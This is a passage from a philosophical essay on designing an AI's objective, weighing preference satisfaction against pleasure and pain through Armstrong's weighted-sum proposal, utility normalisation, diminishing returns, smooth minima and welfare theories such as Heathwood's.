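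The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. People who have been poor or dominated all their lives may stop wanting what they can't get, since constant longing would make life unbearable. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about Jayamma, a woman in southern India who carried bricks at a kiln for decades. Only men there could move up to better-paid work, and Jayamma accepted this as the way things were. An AI that asked what she wanted might never learn that she would benefit from promotion.

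A hedonic term would help only those of these people who are still suffering even though their wants have shrunk. Sen criticised happiness as a measure, as well as desire, because people in hard conditions often learn to take pleasure in small mercies. A landless labourer who has come to terms with his life could score misleadingly well on both satisfied preferences and pleasure, so adding the two scores would not correct the error. Sen and Nussbaum wanted to look instead at what people are able to do and be, such as getting an education or living in good health, which is closer to an objective list.

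Harsanyi's answer to the case of the depressed woman is that only idealised preferences count. That answer would also cover the fox and Jayamma. With more information, Jayamma would probably want the chance of a better job. *Arbital's Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* develops this idea for AI. It asks whether designers would want to be stuck with an off-the-cuff definition of their values a million years later. A separate term for pleasure and pain with a hastily chosen weight would be such a definition.

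But there is more than one way to idealise a person, and as Tomasik points out, the results may differ a great deal. An AI could give the depressed woman accurate information about treatment and leave her mood alone, and she might still refuse because she can't bring herself to care. If it worked out what she would want without the depression, it would probably find that she would accept. It could also predict what she would say ten years from now, which depends on whether she has had treatment by then. A designer who picks the version of her without depression has to explain why depression counts as a distortion and a nun's vocation doesn't. Part of the explanation is that depressed people may wrongly expect that nothing will help. But if all her beliefs were accurate, the difference would be hard to explain without mentioning that depression feels terrible. The objective would then include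 a judgment that misery is bad anyway, as part of the method for finding her preferences.

Tomasik still thinks it is better to choose some plausible method than to give up on idealising. Armstrong is more wary and discards preferences that people would have only in very unusual circumstances, because with enough pressure, drugs or surgery a person might endorse almost anything. This makes his AI harder to manipulate, but limits how far it can consider what someone would want after a profound change of mood.

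### Tomasik's comparison

Tomasik began with strong hedonistic instincts. When he heard of people refusing the experience machine, he first thought they had misjudged the trade-off. He has since moved towards valuing preferences, largely because of the Golden Rule. He wants his own preferences satisfied, including his preference for reducing suffering in the world, and an AI that aimed at his happiness would remove that concern from his brain and fill him with drugs. He thinks treating others well means giving their wishes the same respect.

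He also gives the example of reading a friend's private diary when the friend would certainly never find out. A hedonist can object only because of side effects, such as damage to the reader's character, whereas on the preference view, reading it wrongs the friend directly. Counting preferences also limits how far moralists can impose their own estimates of how good other people's lives are. If most people say they are glad to be alive rather than temporarily unconscious, Tomasik thinks their word should usually settle the matter, but a hedonist can always insist that their pains outweigh their pleasures.

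Tomasik does, however, find feelings easier to count than preferences. Feelings happen at definite times, while a person has countless preferences they never think about. His example is the preference not to be held upside down by an elephant's trunk, and it isn't clear whether an AI should get credit for satisfying it every minute. People's preferences about their own lives also change with age, and someone has to decide whether their past wishes still count. He agrees that when people want something without liking it, as some addicts may, liking should take priority. He expects most such people to wish they didn't have the craving, in which case counting their higher-order preferences would already put liking first.

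Tomasik's hardest case is an imaginary pig that wants above all else to be tortured. The pig doesn't enjoy the torture, yet its desire grows stronger while the torture lasts, and more information wouldn't change its mind. Tomasik responds by comparing a decision to an election in which groups of neurons vote for different actions. He suggests that the pig's emotional system votes against the torture, but the signal gets reversed on its way to the system that controls behaviour. Someone who counts the original votes will conclude that the torture should stop.

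A hybrid view gives weight to the brain's hedonic systems even when they don't determine what the person prefers. It also allows outsiders to overrule people's preferences, which Tomasik calls "neural authoritarianism". Suppose that, counting the effects on a person's neurons, a day at an amusement park would outweigh a kick in the knee, but the person refuses the trade. Tomasik wouldn't force it. He would be more inclined to forbid the kick if the person wanted it but the harm to their neurons outweighed the benefit. He therefore treats feelings as a stronger reason to overrule someone when this prevents a harm than when it imposes a benefit, though he warns that outsiders' guesses about a person's feelings could easily be worse than the person's own.

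Tomasik leans towards idealised preferences, without much confidence, but the philosopher Peter Singer, once a prominent preference utilitarian, has moved towards Sidgwick's hedonistic utilitarianism. Tomasik's example of the pig doesn't strictly require a hedonic term, since he can describe the pig's suffering as a set of frustrated low-level preferences. But an AI would have to look for those preferences in the pig's feelings, because they never appear in the pig's choices.

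### If hedonism might be true

An AI's designers may not know whether hedonism is true. In March 2019, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and decision theory, objected that Armstrong's plan for synthesising human values assumes moral anti-realism, the view that no moral claims are true independently of what people value. If moral realism is correct and the true theory is total hedonistic utilitarianism, then the best future contains the greatest possible balance of pleasure over pain, and an AI built on people's preferences might devote only a small fraction of the universe's resources to producing it. Dai called this "a terrible outcome". His *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* warns more generally that a powerful AI guided by wrong philosophical ideas would probably cause astronomical waste.

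Armstrong replied that the more he works on moral realism, the less coherent it seems. He would defer to anyone with compelling reasons to follow a particular theory, but his attitude to most realist arguments is "define your terms and start proving your claims". If strong evidence for a moral theory turned up, the AI could include it when combining people's preferences, or tell people about it and let them change their minds. He was also willing to add some realist assumptions from the start. He wants an adequate outcome rather than a perfect one, and expected such assumptions to make only a small difference among adequate outcomes.

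Dai wasn't satisfied, because many people seem to have terrible views about how to settle their own values. They could ignore the evidence even after hearing it, and by then Armstrong's plan might have locked in their mistakes. Armstrong suggested giving less weight to such people's higher-order preferences and more to their ordinary ones. This could stop a bad philosophy from taking over someone's values, but it wouldn't lead anyone to hedonism if hedonism were true.

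How much a small chance of hedonism should matter depends partly on how easily people's preferences can be satisfied. Suppose designers think hedonism has a 10% chance of being true and preferences a 90% chance of being the right standard, and give the best possible future a score of 1 on either view. Devoting nine tenths of all resources to pleasure would then have an expected gain of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If satisfaction rises in proportion to resources, people would lose nine tenths of it, an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the designers should refuse. But if people could get 95% of what they want from the remaining tenth, the expected loss would be only 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and the trade looks good. Armstrong thinks that most preferences have diminishing returns and that the future's resources are vast, which means a compromise with hedonism would sacrifice less preference satisfaction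 than it first appears. The calculation relies on scoring the two views on the same scale, and there is no obvious neutral way to do that.

Dai used hedonistic utilitarianism only as an example and was not asking for a hedonic term. Dai would rather avoid any plan that commits an AI to a particular view of ethics, including one that fixes the value of pleasure in advance. Hedonism could also be false, and *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future* expresses the opposite worry, about a future full of pleasure but with little else of value. Uncertainty about ethics is therefore at least as strong a reason to keep the AI's objective open to correction as it is to add a term for pleasure.

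### A term for severe suffering only

Designers could leave pleasure out and score only severe suffering. The term would stay at zero through boredom, nerves and ordinary sadness, and would fall steeply once a person's suffering passed some threshold. This would give an AI no reason to push films on the man who visits his father, since an afternoon of low mood is far from the threshold. The AI also couldn't improve its score by manufacturing happiness.

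Tomasik gives a reason for treating suffering differently from pleasure. Some people say they wouldn't accept one second of torture in return for eternal bliss, but few say they would accept endless headaches and nausea for one second of some wonderful experience. He would treat the refusal of torture as an extremely strong but finite preference, because an infinite weight would let one person's fear of torture override everyone else's interests. He adds that people trade mild pain for mild pleasure even while the pain lasts, but that somebody in bad enough agony might not agree to let it continue for any amount of pleasure.

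A second reason comes from lives that are painful but otherwise good. *Lopsided Lives* (2017) discusses lives with very little pleasure and a lot of pain, but also plenty of satisfied desire, knowledge and friendship. An ordinary weighted sum implies that enough friendship and knowledge can make up for any finite amount of agony. Anyone who finds this hard to believe has a reason to want a steep penalty at the bottom of the pleasure-pain scale, or a minimum that the AI may not trade away.

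People sometimes choose to suffer severely. Tomasik mentions a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling, and the philosopher Toby Ord, who says he would accept a day of torture for ten years of happy life. Tomasik would vehemently refuse Ord's trade, but might let someone else make it after careful deliberation, perhaps including a trial of some torture. A hunger striker may suffer more than the monk and have better reasons. An AI that stopped all of them would override some of the most carefully considered choices people make.

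An exception for suffering that people have chosen would let the hunger striker continue, but it would also leave the depressed woman unprotected, because she has declined treatment. Designers could instead make the exception depend on whether people still accept the suffering while they are in it. That would help somebody who agreed to a day of torture and begged for it to end after an hour, though Ord might later be angry that the AI had deprived him of his ten years. It wouldn't help the woman, who keeps refusing treatment at her lowest. To help her, the AI would have to tell whether her refusal comes from her illness or her values, and it can't learn that by measuring how much she suffers.

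## Adding the two with weights: Armstrong's proposal

Armstrong proposed a compromise that designers could use without first settling whether pleasure matters apart from preferences. The AI scores each outcome twice, once for how well it satisfies people's preferences (U_p) and once for their pleasure and pain (U_h), and maximises a weighted sum:

U(q) = q·U_p + (1 − q)·U_h

The weight q ranges from 0, where the AI counts only pleasure and pain, to 1, where it counts only preferences.

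Armstrong claimed that every q from 5% to 95% would lead to an acceptable future, although the futures would differ enormously. At 5%, people would generally be happy, and the AI would follow their preferences when this didn't make them unhappy. At 95%, it would carry out any preference that didn't cause huge amounts of misery. He thought few people would risk the survival of the universe to change q within that range. He worried more about values near 0 or 1. With q near 0, people would be happy but would no longer matter as agents, which he called a clear disaster. With q near 1, they might always be miserable, as in the depression case.

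The claim concerns cases where the two scores conflict. If people had a harmless pill that made them happy and left them free to follow all their preferences, the AI could maximize both U_p and U_h, and any q between 0 and 1 would give the same result. Armstrong set such cases aside, but partial versions of the pill may be common. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, discusses "hybrid goods", which combine what different moral views value. For example, hedonists who want bliss and objective-list theorists who want wisdom might agree on a society whose members have both. The more such goods there are, the less the choice of q matters. But Forethought expects few of them between views that hold that twice the resources are always worth twice as much, because the best use of resources on one such view is probably very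 specific and worth little on another.

### What a weight of one half means

Suppose designers choose q = 1/2 and then double every number in U_h. The new numbers describe people's pleasure and pain just as well as the old ones, but the AI now maximises ½U_p + U_h. Multiplying a whole objective by a positive number doesn't change the AI's choices, so it chooses as if it were maximising ⅓U_p + ⅔U_h. Doubling U_h therefore has the same effect as lowering q from 1/2 to 1/3. More generally, multiplying U_h by a positive number k turns a weight of q into q/(q + k(1 − q)).

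At q = 0.05, the bottom of Armstrong's range, a point of pleasure counts 19 times as much as a point of preference satisfaction, and at q = 0.95, the top, the ratio is reversed. Designers who aim for equal weights but get the scale of U_h wrong by a factor of ten therefore stay inside the range, at about 0.09 or 0.91, while an error of a factor of a thousand puts them far outside it. When a commenter asked how he would standardise the two functions, Armstrong replied that the method didn't have to be particularly good, as long as the results weren't crazy. He suggested that people could rank the intensity of their preferences against the intensity of their enjoyments.

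### Setting the scale, and the long tail of pain

Armstrong had already worked on normalisation with Toby Ord, Owen Cotton-Barratt and William MacAskill, and describes the results in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. They were mainly interested in people who are unsure which moral theory is right, but the mathematics also applies to U_p and U_h. Min-max normalisation rescales each score so that the gap between the worst and best results the AI could bring about is 1. Mean-max normalisation does the same for the gap between the best result and the average result of choosing at random. Variance normalisation divides each score by its standard deviation, which measures how widely the results spread around their average.

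In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, Armstrong interprets min-max as how much someone would pay to take control of the decision from an enemy who wants the worst for them, and mean-max as how much they would pay to take it from a random process.

These methods can give very different results. Suppose an AI has 100 possible plans for someone. One leaves the person in agony, with a pleasure score of −100. Another 39 leave them feeling neutral, at 0, and 60 leave them content, at +5. The plans' preference scores are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The table shows how much two changes in feeling are worth at q = 1/2, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the best and worst plans for the person's preferences.

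| Normalisation | From neutral to content | From agony to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Mean-max | 0.83 | 16.7 |
| Variance | 0.14 | 2.8 |

With min-max, the pleasure scale runs over 105 points, so the five points from neutral to content are worth 5/105, or just under 0.05. The AI would give up the person's contentment for any larger gain in preference satisfaction. At q = 0.95, a gain of 0.0025 would be enough. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that because people can suffer far more intensely than they can enjoy themselves, an AI with such a scale would try hard to prevent agony but might leave everyone slightly unhappy all the time. The commenter considered that much better than many possible futures, but still not very good.

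New technology could make the distortion worse. If somebody invented a drug that produced pleasures of +500, the scale would grow to 600 points and ordinary contentment would be worth less than 0.01, although it would feel no different. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) objects similarly to scales that depend on the best and worst possible futures. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using such a scale would then have had to give some moral views less than a billionth of their earlier weight, which Forethought finds absurd.

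Mean-max has the opposite fault. In the example, the average plan scores 2 and the best scores 5, so mean-max divides by only 3, and the hedonic term overwhelms the preference term. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) reject mean-max largely because it gives more influence to a score with a few terrible outcomes than to its mirror image with a few wonderful ones.

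They tentatively prefer variance normalisation because they want each score to have equal influence on the choice. In their main argument, they treat a score as a point in space, with one coordinate for each option. A score that rates all the options equally has no influence, and any other score's standard deviation is proportional to its distance from the nearest such score. Equalising the standard deviations therefore puts every score at the same distance from having no influence. They acknowledge that other ways of measuring distance would support other methods, including min-max.

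It isn't obvious that pleasure and preferences should count equally. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss the objection that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly, so a theory on which more is at stake should perhaps count for more. Someone who thinks agony matters far more than most preferences could likewise object to any rule that scales it down to match them. Variance normalisation also depends on how designers count the options. Listing twenty nearly identical plans instead of one changes the standard deviation but not the min-max scale. This is one reason Armstrong thought min-max had the best formal properties, though mean-max appealed to him more.

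Developers already use variance normalisation to combine rewards in training. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes subtracting each reward's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that no reward dominates just because of its units. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) does the same for two bonus rewards before adding each at a weight of 0.1. Both calculate the average and spread from the current batch of outputs. If designers normalised U_h this way, the same pain would count for less whenever the batch contained a wider range of feelings.

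*Best utility normalisation method to date?*, a later proposal by Armstrong, deals with the long tail more directly. It replaces the random choice among all plans with a lottery that picks one score and follows the plan rated highest on it. A plan that is rated highest on neither score then has no effect on the scale, so the mere possibility of agony no longer makes contentment look trivial. The tail returns, however, if someone's preferences, as the AI understands them, lead to agony. Another problem is that q counts twice if it also sets the odds in the lottery. The score with better odds gets a smaller gap and therefore a larger boost, which q then multiplies again. With two scores this squares the ratio of their weights, so an intended q of 0.95 works like 0.997. Designers could avoid the double counting here by running the lottery at even odds and applying q afterwards.

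### Pleasure that counts twice

People's preferences already include pleasure, so U(q) counts it once inside U_p and again in U_h. Suppose a man's preferences give pleasure a weight of 0.3 and everything else 0.7, and that both scores measure his pleasure on the same scale. At q = 0.8, its total weight in the AI's objective is

0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.44

and everything else gets 0.56. The designers may think they have given pleasure a weight of 0.2, but they have raised it from 0.3 to 0.44. Unless pleasure is all he cares about, its total weight matches his own only at q = 1. At q = 0.05 it would be 0.965.

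The hedonic term makes the most difference for people who care least about pleasure. At q = 0.8, it raises the weight on pleasure from 0.9 to 0.92 for someone who values pleasure highly, but from 0.05 to 0.24, nearly five times the original weight, for an ascetic. Someone worried that preferences can neglect misery may welcome this, because the term adds the most weight where that neglect is greatest. But it adds just as much for people who thought carefully about comfort and decided that it hardly mattered to them, which makes the optimality argument's complaint about a separate term more serious in their case.

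Designers could remove pleasure from U_p before adding the two scores. Then q alone would set how much pleasure counts, but this would discard the person's own view of how much it matters. The designers' weight would apply equally to an ascetic and a pleasure-lover. The designers would also have to separate a man's wish to enjoy dinner with his daughter from his wish to have dinner with her, a distinction he may never have made himself.

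### When the two goals share a budget

In describing life at 5% and at 95%, Armstrong assumes that the AI keeps serving the goal with the smaller weight. Whether it does depends on returns, meaning how much each extra unit of resources adds to a score.

Suppose an AI divides a single budget between preferences and pleasure, with constant returns on both. Spending a share *s* on preferences gives U_p = *s*, and spending the rest on pleasure gives U_h = 1 − *s*, so the AI maximises q*s* + (1 − q)(1 − *s*). This sum increases with *s* when q is above 1/2 and decreases when q is below it, so the AI spends everything on preferences in the first case and everything on pleasure in the second. An AI with q = 0.51 would therefore behave exactly like one with q = 1, and almost every value of q in Armstrong's range would produce one of the extremes he wanted to avoid.

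Armstrong gives a toy example that works in much the same way. A robot earns one reward for each turn on a left-hand square and another for each turn on a right-hand square. It weights them 50.1% and 49.9%, so it goes left and stays there forever. If each reward instead shrinks very slowly as the robot spends more turns on the corresponding square, the robot keeps returning to both.

With diminishing returns, the AI divides its budget so that the last unit spent on either goal adds the same amount to U(q). If U_p = √*s* and U_h = √(1 − *s*), the share for preferences is *s* = q²/(q² + (1 − q)²). Returns could also diminish much faster, as in the last row of the next table, which uses the logarithmic score ln(1 + 1,000,000*x*)/ln(1,000,001), where *x* is a goal's share of the budget. A tiny fraction of the resources then provides most of the benefit.

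| Returns | U_p and U_h at q = 0.6 | U_p and U_h at q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.00 and 0.00 | 1.00 and 0.00 |
| Square root | 0.83 and 0.55 | 1.00 and 0.05 |
| Logarithmic | 0.96 and 0.93 | 1.00 and 0.78 |

Diminishing returns alone aren't enough to make the claim hold at 95%, since with square-root returns the pleasure score falls to 0.05. The logarithmic case fits the claim well, and Armstrong would probably consider it the most realistic, because he expects vast resources and strongly diminishing returns. He makes an exception for preferences that directly oppose each other, such as wanting pain and wanting to reduce it. Forethought is less sure about the returns. Some people might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, and as people grow richer, more of their spending goes to whichever preference levels off most slowly. If designers fix the scale of U_h in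 advance and keep counting twice as much bliss as twice as good, most of a large enough budget could go to pleasure even at q = 0.95.

The weighted sum can also miss a good compromise when returns aren't the problem. Suppose an AI can choose between plans with (U_p, U_h) scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). The third plan's weighted sum is 0.45 for every q. The first two plans each get 0.5 at q = 1/2, and one of them gets more at any other q, so the AI never picks the third. Yet many people would pick it, and neither of the other plans beats it on both scores.

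Engineers know this limitation well. A weighted sum with positive weights never selects a plan if another would raise one score without lowering the other, according to a theorem quoted in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026). But some plans pass this test and still aren't selected under any choice of weights. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, explains that weighted sums find only the parts of a trade-off curve that bulge outwards. *SURF* (2026) tested two curves that bend inwards. On each, weighted sums with evenly spaced weights found only the two endpoints, while a rule that minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score found 16 different points. If pleasure and preferences trade off along such a curve, varying q from 5% to 95% would make the AI switch abruptly from one extreme to the other.

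### What a given q can guarantee

A short calculation shows how much preference satisfaction the hedonic term can cost. Let *a* be the outcome with the highest U_p, and let *b* be the outcome the AI chooses because it has the highest U(q). Since *b* scores at least as well as *a* on U(q),

q·U_p(*b*) + (1 − q)·U_h(*b*) ≥ q·U_p(*a*) + (1 − q)·U_h(*a*)

Putting the preference scores on one side and the pleasure scores on the other, and dividing by q, gives

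U_p(*a*) − U_p(*b*) ≤ ((1 − q)/q)·(U_h(*b*) − U_h(*a*))

The left-hand side is the loss in preference satisfaction. If both scales run from 0 to 1, the gain in pleasure can't exceed 1, so the loss can't exceed (1 − q)/q. At q = 0.95 this limit is about 0.053, so people keep nearly all the preference satisfaction they could have had. At q = 0.5 the limit is 1, the whole scale, and at q = 0.05 it is 19, so neither limit rules out a total loss.

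Repeating the same steps with the two scores exchanged shows that the loss of pleasure is at most q/(1 − q). Pleasure can therefore lose only a little at q = 0.05, but it has no guarantee at q = 0.95. At q = 0.5, neither score has a guarantee. Armstrong's claim therefore needs further assumptions about which outcomes are available, such as the strongly diminishing returns in the logarithmic example, because it doesn't follow from the form of the sum alone.

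Even with the strong guarantee at q = 0.95, a loss of 0.053 may not be small. If the bottom of the preference scale is the worst thing a powerful AI could do to someone, a twentieth of the scale might cover the whole difference between a rich life and a dull one.

The guarantee also limits how much the AI can do for someone miserable. At q = 0.95 on these scales, the AI will never give up more than 0.053 of preference satisfaction to relieve misery, however severe. Suppose it has three plans for the depressed woman and takes her refusals as her preferences.

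| Plan | U_p | U_h |
|---|---|---|
| Accept her refusals | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Keep suggesting visits and treatment | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Press treatment on her | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The AI accepts her refusals at any q above about 0.62 and presses treatment on her at any q below about 0.46. It keeps making suggestions only in the narrow band between. Other numbers would move these boundaries, but choosing q from Armstrong's range doesn't ensure that she gets help. His description of an AI that stops short of huge misery at 95% is right only if the scale makes severe misery count for many times more than most preferences. At q = 0.95, the AI would choose the second plan over the first only if doing so added more than 4.75 to U_h, on a scale that only goes up to 1.

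### Whether an adequate future is good enough

Another commenter asked why q = 0.05 wasn't already close enough to 0 to be a disaster. If lowering q from 1 to 0.05 halved people's preference satisfaction, and U_p were the correct utility function, the loss would be as bad as a 50% risk of extinction. The commenter doubted that anyone should call this adequate.

Armstrong replied that he found it hard to make sense of one function being correct. He argued that people have a bit of U_p and a bit of U_h in them, and that no value of q is the true one. They can judge a value of q only by their other preferences, also vague and partly contradictory. He admitted that this argument was handwavy and tried to improve it. He wrote that losing something they value seems to bother people much more than gaining more of it pleases them, and that maximising one preference tends to push the others to extremes,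 so a mixture captures what people want better than any single preference does. Following a formal theory that favoured one of the extremes would mean rejecting the preferences people actually have, and he saw no reason to do that even if the theory were correct.

This is a good reason not to search for the exact value of q, but a weaker one for accepting everything between 5% and 95%. Even if no exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, some men are clearly not bald. Likewise, 5% could be clearly too low for most people.

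Forethought gives a more general reason to worry about merely adequate futures. It calls a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best one humanity could realistically achieve. A future has exactly half that value if getting it for certain is as good as a 50–50 gamble between the best future and extinction. Forethought argues that on most plausible moral views very few futures are mostly great, because a single flaw can be enough to rule one out. One of its examples is a mistaken theory of well-being, which could lead people to wrongly pursue only bliss or to wrongly neglect it.

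Forethought's simplest model multiplies several factors instead of adding them. With five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is only about 0.03. A future that scores 0.95 on preferences and 0.05 on pleasure gets about 0.9 from Armstrong's sum at q = 0.95, but under 0.05 if the two scores are multiplied. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that factors between 0 and 1 leave out futures that are worse than nothing. This matters here because pleasure scores can be negative. If both scores were negative, their product would be positive, and the AI would treat a future that is bad on both measures as a good one.

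*Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* includes the reply that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value might still be wildly better than the world today, and that all its joy and freedom would be real. Armstrong also used a low standard of comparison. He called futures adequate because they avoid disaster and are clearly better than what an AI would produce by maximising some random function.

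The two sides also disagree about gambles. Armstrong expected most people to refuse to risk the universe for a better q. If they would refuse even a 50–50 gamble between their ideal future and extinction, then by their own ranking the adequate future has more than half the ideal's value. Forethought accepts that this attitude is natural, but argues that few plausible moral theories support it. The refusal is strong evidence for Armstrong's view if people's preferences are the standard, but much weaker evidence if those preferences may be mistaken.

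### Protecting the lower score

Armstrong suspected that a weighted sum might not be the best way to combine the two scores. He values reducing both poverty and existential risk, and he would be content to work on only one of them if it did the most good. He also values being generous and reading interesting books, but would complain if he ended up never doing one of them again. For values of the second sort he suggested a smooth minimum, which pays more attention to whichever score is lower. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) discusses a version that, for U_p and U_h, is

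(U_p·e^(−αU_p) + U_h·e^(−αU_h)) / (e^(−αU_p) + e^(−αU_h))

The result is close to the lower of the two scores when α is large and close to their ordinary average when α is small. With α = 10, the depressed woman's three plans score about 0.05, 0.47 and 0.36. The AI chooses the second plan and keeps making suggestions, and its designers don't have to find the narrow range of q that would have led to the same choice.

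However, this formula can lower the combined score when one of the two scores rises. If α is 10 and U_h is 0.1, raising U_p from 0.2 to 0.9 lowers the combined score from about 0.13 to 0.10, so the AI would have a reason to frustrate the person's preferences. Another smooth minimum, −(1/α)·ln(e^(−αU_p) + e^(−αU_h)), avoids this because it always rises when either score rises.

Any minimum also needs a zero for each scale. Adding 1 to every preference score doesn't change which option a weighted sum picks, but it would almost always make pleasure the lower score, which is the one a minimum protects. Pleasure seems to have a natural neutral point, but preference scores don't. Armstrong suggested basing the zero on how the person sees the status quo, and raising or lowering it to make a preference less or more important. The choice of zero would then have much of the effect that q has in the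 sum.

Armstrong would rather not have designers make such choices. In *Relative exchange rate between preferences*, he describes the smooth minimum as a form of strongly diminishing returns and says the ideal is to copy how people make trade-offs. Researchers can estimate weights this way, and *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) proposes fitting the starting weights for several objectives to data on human preferences. But a q learned from people's choices would only repeat what U_p already contains, so it would not independently protect people whose choices neglect their own misery.

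The same paper warns that maximising the worst-scoring objective can make an AI overly cautious and cause it to miss good trade-offs. If a man has incurable pain and his pleasure score can't rise above 0.1, an AI that considered only the lower score would have no reason to help him finish his memoirs. A rule based on shortfalls from the best achievable score would treat him better, because pain that nobody can relieve wouldn't count as a shortfall. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) tested several ways of combining goals in resource-allocation problems, and a smoothed rule of this kind was the most robust on trade-off curves that bend sharply inwards. But the rule depends on the best achievable scores, which the system had to estimate as it went along.

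Designers could instead limit suffering by setting a fixed minimum for U_h and having the AI follow preferences above it. The AI would keep suggesting treatment to the depressed woman if the minimum were 0.2, and would press treatment on her if it were 0.5.

Even a very large penalty for misery may not be as safe as a floor. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) reports experiments in which systems with heavily weighted penalties for discrimination still discriminated significantly when they had little data to learn from. An AI with little evidence about how someone feels could make a similar mistake about their misery. A floor would fail too if the AI merely compared its best guess with the limit, so the AI would need to leave a margin for error.

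Designers would also have to decide how much risk a floor allows. Nearly every plan, even a drive to the beach, carries a small chance of severe suffering, so a floor that allowed no risk would rule out almost everything. Choosing an acceptable probability means deciding how to trade off suffering against everything else. Sometimes no available plan keeps a person above the floor. If the AI then tried to get as close to the floor as possible, it would sedate a dying woman who would rather be in pain and awake to talk to her children.

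## Whether pleasure is a kind of desire, or desire a kind of pleasure

Armstrong's sum and its alternatives all assume that U_p and U_h measure different things. Some philosophers would deny this. If feeling pleasure is just a way of getting what one wants, an AI that adds U_h to U_p may count the same desires twice. If wanting something is just being disposed to take pleasure in it, U_p may measure pleasure indirectly.

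### Wanting what one feels

The warmth of the sun, the taste of a cold beer and the smell of fresh bread are all pleasant, but they don't seem to share a feeling. Heathwood (2007), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, argues that they share only a relation to the desires of the person who has them. On his view, a sensation is pleasant at a given moment if the person feeling it wants, at that moment and for its own sake, to be feeling it. It is unpleasant if the person wants, in the same way, not to be feeling it. By "wanting" he means favouring something, and he thinks people can favour what they already have.

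Each condition blocks a counterexample. Somebody cleaning a cut with alcohol may want the sting because it shows that the alcohol is working, but not for its own sake. Heathwood once longed to taste a sugary cereal from his childhood, and hated it when he got it. He stopped wanting the taste at the first mouthful, so he never wanted the sensation while he was having it. When his wife unexpectedly massaged his shoulders, he hadn't wanted a massage beforehand, but he wanted the sensations as soon as he noticed them. The requirement that people want *that very* sensation deals with someone who wishes she could smell roses and doesn't realise that she is smelling them.

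The account also explains why pleasant and unpleasant are opposites, since wanting something is clearly the opposite of wanting it not to be so. It is hard to see why any two feelings should be opposites, just as a note on a piano isn't the opposite of a note on a banjo. Heathwood adds that pleasure and displeasure then share a scale, the strength of desire, so people can weigh one against the other. By the same reasoning, if U_p and U_h both consist of desires, designers could in principle measure them in one unit and would not have to invent an exchange rate. They would still have to find out how strongly people want things.

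### From two theories of well-being to one

*Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* applies a similar idea to well-being. Heathwood starts with the simple view that people are better off whenever they get what they want, and amends it twice. Suppose a man has wanted rock music at his fiftieth birthday party all his life, but comes to prefer easy listening a week before the party. Playing rock would satisfy decades of desire but do him no good, so a desire should count only while the person has it. Now suppose a traveller meets a sick stranger, hopes she will recover, and never hears of her again. Her recovery doesn't seem to make the traveller's life better, so a desire should count only if the person believes it is satisfied. The value of a life is then the total strength of the desires a person has and believes satisfied, minus the total strength of those the person has and believes frustrated.

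Heathwood also amends hedonism. Someone who wants peace and quiet rather than thrilling sensations, and gets it, can have a very good life, so a hedonist should count being pleased *that* something is the case as well as pleasant sensations. To be pleased that something is the case, Heathwood argues, is to want it for its own sake and believe that it is so. Al Gore was delighted for a time about winning the presidential election because he wanted to win and believed he had. The amended hedonism and the amended desire theory therefore add up the same things, and Heathwood concludes that they are one theory.

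This theory gives no weight to desires whose satisfaction the person never notices. A father who wanted his children not to starve after his death gains nothing when somebody feeds them. Heathwood accepts this, and says that any duty to carry out the wishes of the dead must be based on something other than their welfare. A mother who wrongly believes that her son is dead is as badly off, in that respect, as if he were. People who dislike these results could count only true beliefs, or give them more weight than false ones. Heathwood thinks hedonists could make the same change, so the two theories would still coincide, though it is less clear that many hedonists would want to.

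Heathwood also discusses a man who feels so guilty about past crimes that he wants to be badly off, and so takes an arduous, boring and insignificant job. The man has got what he wanted, so a desire theory seems to imply that he is doing well. Heathwood denies this because he thinks that to be bored is to want to be doing something else, so each day at work satisfies one of the man's desires but frustrates a great many others.

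If that is right, nobody can be miserable without minding it. Even if the depressed woman has thought things through and accepted her misery, she must still want, hour by hour, not to feel as she does. An AI that added up those desires would have a reason to help her without a separate term for pleasure and pain, but one that followed her considered ranking, on which feeling better isn't worth the treatment, would still leave her alone. So the original disagreement becomes one about which of her desires to count.

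### Feelings that nobody notices

Stepping on a tack seems to hurt because of how it feels, regardless of what the person then wants. *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure* (Bramble, 2013) defends an unfashionable theory that fits this intuition. On this theory, an experience is pleasant if it contains one particular kind of feeling, which Bramble calls "the pleasant feeling", and unpleasant if it contains the corresponding unpleasant feeling.

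Bramble's main argument against desire accounts uses an example from Daniel Haybron. Someone lives with a whining refrigerator for so long that she stops hearing it. When the compressor cuts out, she notices the silence and a painful headache. The noise had apparently been spoiling her day, but she can't have wanted the experience to stop, because she didn't know she was having it. A defender of the desire account could say that she *would* have wanted it to stop if she had been aware of it. Bramble replies that awareness changes some experiences. People who are absorbed in an activity may enjoy it so much because they aren't attending to how it feels.

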